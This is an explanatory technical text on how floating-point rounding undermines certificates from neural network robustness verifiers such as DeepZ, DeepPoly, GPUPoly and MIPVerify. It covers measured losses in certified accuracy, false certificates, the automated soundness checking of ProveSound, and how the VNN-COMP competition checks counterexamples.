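Every certificate counted so far covers one network, one image, one perturbation set and one model of arithmetic. Retraining the network or slightly increasing ε means running the verifier again. The area and soundness arguments for DeepZ's transformers treat weights, pixels and neuron values as real numbers, but a deployed network rounds nearly every result it computes.

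### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store these values as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring float32 numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

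A neuron often adds hundreds of products, and different programs add them in different orders. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch and found that the first layer's outputs usually differed slightly. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic therefore analyses a function that none of these programs computes exactly.

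Rounding errors are small. When float32 rounds to the nearest number, the relative error of one operation is normally at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. If a neuron adds n products in any order, the total error is at most about n·u times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 784 pixels, n·u is about 0.00005.

Suppose a proof in real arithmetic shows that the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least m over the whole perturbation set. If rounding moves each score by at most e, the computed difference is at least m − 2e, so rounding cannot change the label when m is greater than 2e. A verifier that ignores rounding accepts any positive m, including values no greater than 2e.

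The verifier also rounds its own results, so m may be too high. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) treats rounding in the network and rounding in the verifier as separate problems. A verifier that computes with exact fractions solves only the problem of its own rounding.

### Interval coefficients in DeepZ and DeepPoly

DeepZ accounts for rounding in four steps:

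1. It replaces every coefficient of a zonotope expression with an interval, so a neuron becomes [α₀, β₀] + [α₁, β₁]·ε₁ + … instead of α₀ + α₁ε₁ + ….
2. After each calculation, it rounds the lower end of the interval down and the upper end up.
3. It computes the slope λ and the error term μ of each ReLU as intervals in the same way.
4. It adds error terms, following a method that Antoine Miné published in 2004 for analysing floating-point programs.

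As an example, take a neuron x = 0.5 + 1.5ε₁, which ranges over [−1, 2], and let the computer keep only three decimal places. The exact values are λ = 2/3 and μ = 1/3, so DeepZ would store [0.666, 0.667] and [0.333, 0.334]. After multiplying and adding with outward rounding, it gets

y = [0.666, 0.668] + [0.999, 1.001]·ε₁ + [0.333, 0.334]·ε₂.

This expression bounds y by [−0.669, 2.003]. Exact arithmetic gives [−0.667, 2], which lies inside.

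Outward rounding alone protects against errors in the verifier's calculation, and against errors in a network that performs the same operations in the same order. If the network adds its products in a different order, its result can fall just outside the interval. The error terms in the fourth step are meant to cover this difference. Singh and colleagues state that they account for different rounding modes and for the fact that floating-point operations are neither associative nor distributive.

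DeepPoly also uses interval coefficients, which complicates back-substitution. Two terms that should cancel may leave a coefficient such as [−0.001, 0.001]. Its sign is unknown, so DeepPoly can't choose between the variable's upper and lower bounding lines and uses the variable's stored numerical range instead. For sigmoid and tanh, rounding can tilt a bounding line so that it cuts through the curve just before the end of the range. Singh and colleagues note that this happens frequently for small perturbations. DeepPoly checks for it and uses a box if needed.

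### Other processors, libraries and number formats

DeepZ's error terms allow for any order of addition, so a certificate should remain valid on a different processor or with a different library, as long as the program still computes each neuron by multiplying and adding directly, in the number format the verifier assumed.

Many libraries don't meet this condition. To save time, they may compute convolutions with the Winograd algorithm or fast Fourier transforms, which produce different intermediate values and rounding errors. Jia and Rinard warn that these methods would invalidate the guarantees of DeepZ and DeepPoly or require a new analysis. The same applies to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than float32. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state exactly which implementations their results cover.

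Some systems replace extremely small numbers with zero, and Murray had to change the constants in the error bounds to allow for this. A user also has to check which floating-point format a verifier assumes. For example, GPUPoly's double-precision mode certifies a network that runs in 64-bit arithmetic (float64), so its certificates don't automatically cover the same network in float32.

Quantisation changes a network more than ordinary rounding does, because it replaces the weights and neuron values with small integers. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* bounds the change in the outputs by propagating one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantised one, then subtracting them. Within the permitted range, rounding to the nearest integer moves a value by at most 0.5, so a zonotope can represent the error with one new noise symbol of weight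 0.5. If each score changes by at most e, a certificate for the original network also holds for the quantised one when the certified margin m is greater than 2e.

Quantisation can also make verification easier. Jia and Rinard explain that if all weights and neuron values are multiples of sufficiently large fixed steps, a program can remove all differences between implementations by rounding each sum to the nearest permitted value.

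### The cost in precision

The precision a verifier loses by allowing for rounding depends strongly on the number format. Murray measured this loss for GPUPoly, the graphics-card version of DeepPoly, on five fully connected networks. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, with 62 classes in one version and 47 in the other.

| Dataset | ε | No rounding in the network | float32, lenient | float32, as shipped |
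|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0107 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.0089 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.0107 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.0107 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

For float64 networks, the results were the same as in the "no rounding" column, so soundness did not reduce precision. For float32 networks, GPUPoly's own float32 mode certified almost nothing except on MNIST. Murray also built a more lenient version, which runs the analysis in double precision and deliberately underestimates the network's float32 rounding errors. Even this version lost most of its certificates on three of the five networks.

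Most of the lost certificates are probably for images that are robust. GPUPoly allows for the worst possible rounding error in every product, and these allowances accumulate with the width and depth of the network. The problem is worse with 16-bit numbers, for which the relative error u is 2⁻¹¹. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, n·u is then 1.5, so the bound on the rounding error is larger than the values. The lenient version certified nothing at this precision on any of the five networks.

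Convolutional networks might lose less, at least in their early layers. A 3×3 filter on a colour image adds 27 products, whereas a fully connected neuron on a CIFAR-10 image adds 3,072. Murray didn't test any convolutional networks.

Murray's own certifier avoids much of this loss by handling rounding once, at the output. It multiplies the radius by a bound on how fast the scores can change (a Lipschitz constant), adds a bound on the total rounding error, and compares the sum with the difference between the scores. In float32, its most precise mode kept at least 98.3% of its real-arithmetic certified accuracy on four of the networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. Its perturbation set is different, though, because it limits the Euclidean distance between images instead of the change in each pixel.

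### Certificates that failed in practice

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network with the same layer sizes as ConvSmall. They used 32 images per dataset and five convolution implementations, which gave 320 cases. In 82 of these cases, they found an image that the network misclassified although MIPVerify had certified the perturbation set containing it. The Winograd implementation, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

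Jia and Rinard deliberately searched for cases in which the proof only just succeeded, so this result is not a failure rate for ordinary images. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the borderline versions. Its imprecision thus gave it some protection, but Jia and Rinard found false certificates from CROWN too when they could also choose the network.

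In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed that rounding can make the robustness computed by a complete verifier differ from the network's actual robustness. They point out that a complete verifier's guarantee assumes both exact arithmetic in the network and a reliable verifier.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem either. Murray examined a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. On three ordinarily trained float32 networks, Murray found false certificates only at Euclidean radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search for misclassified images near the certified test images found none. On networks with maliciously chosen weights, however, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST and 7.9% of those on CIFAR-10, all at the standard radii. Rounding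 is therefore a much greater concern when the network comes from an untrusted source.

Murray also cites 2025 research on networks whose behaviour changes with the order of summation or the numerical precision. Even a verifier with sound rounding can fail on such a network if it assumes different arithmetic from the system that runs the network.

Certifying a slightly larger ε than necessary does not reliably compensate for rounding error because, as Jia and Rinard argue, an unsound verifier gives no limit on its error. Most verifiers still assume real arithmetic. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, CORA, NeuralSAT and NNV among those that assume it both for the network and for their own calculations. PyRAT rounds its own intervals outward, while DeepZ and DeepPoly also account for rounding in the network.

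### Errors in the mathematics and in the code

A certificate can also be wrong because the transformer is mathematically unsound. For example, DeepZ's published formula for S-shaped functions is missing brackets. If the formula is used as printed for the sigmoid on [−5, 0], the strip reaches only 0.480 at x = 0, where the sigmoid is 0.5, so the true output lies outside the strip even with exact arithmetic.

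Researchers usually prove transformers sound by hand. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which automates these proofs. The developer first describes the verifier in a small language called ConstraintFlow, specifying what the verifier stores for each neuron, what those data imply about the neuron's value, and how each operation updates them.

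ProveSound must show that the rules are sound for every possible network. It therefore builds a symbolic network, a small graph with unknown weights, values and bounds that represents any part of a network to which a rule could apply. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions, to look for a case in which the output falls outside its new bounds. If no such case exists, the rule is sound.

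For DeepZ's rule at an unstable ReLU, the solver would search for values with l < 0 < u and l ≤ x ≤ u where max(0, x) lies below λx or above λx + 2μ. No such values exist. If a developer mistakenly wrote λx + μ as the upper line, the solver could return the counterexample l = −1 and u = x = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1 but the line reaches only 0.75. ProveSound can check zonotope transformers such as DeepZ's because ConstraintFlow includes unknowns between −1 and 1, which serve as noise symbols.

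A ProveSound proof covers the mathematical rules over real numbers, but the program that implements them may still contain a bug, such as a wrong array index, or round incorrectly. ConstraintFlow is separate from the implementation because existing verifiers are large programs that are hard to verify directly. Murray's certifier has the same limitation, since a proof assistant checked its theory but not the Python program used in the experiments.

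Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, tests for bugs by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the results lie within the computed bounds. A result outside the bounds reveals an error, but passing the test doesn't prove that the code is correct.

Another approach is to verify the network's own code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general program verifiers on 912 verification tasks. None correctly proved more than 76 properties in any configuration. The verifier ESBMC, in its basic configuration, answered 162 tasks correctly but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. PeSCo gave 10 to 27 false proofs, depending on the configuration. According to Murray, the largest network in this benchmark has only about 170,000 parameters.

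### How VNN-COMP checks counterexamples

Rounding also makes it hard to decide which verifier is right when two disagree. In earlier years, the organisers of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that fell outside the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance. As a result, one tool could correctly prove that no counterexample existed within the limits while another found one just outside them, and both answers could count as correct.

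Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime and check the output:

- If the output also meets the conditions for a counterexample exactly, the organisers class the answer as correct, and it refutes any tool that claimed a proof.
- If the output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they class it separately as "correct with tolerance". The tool still receives full points, but the answer can't refute another tool's proof.

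For example, suppose a counterexample requires a rival label to score at least as high as the correct label. If the rival's score is 0.00005 too low, the counterexample falls into the second class.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases remain. The fixed software makes the verdict reproducible, but ONNX Runtime also rounds, and another program might give a different verdict. A verifier that assumes real numbers could therefore produce a mathematically correct proof and still be penalized for a wrong answer, if rounding in ONNX Runtime makes an input that narrowly satisfies the property appear to violate it.
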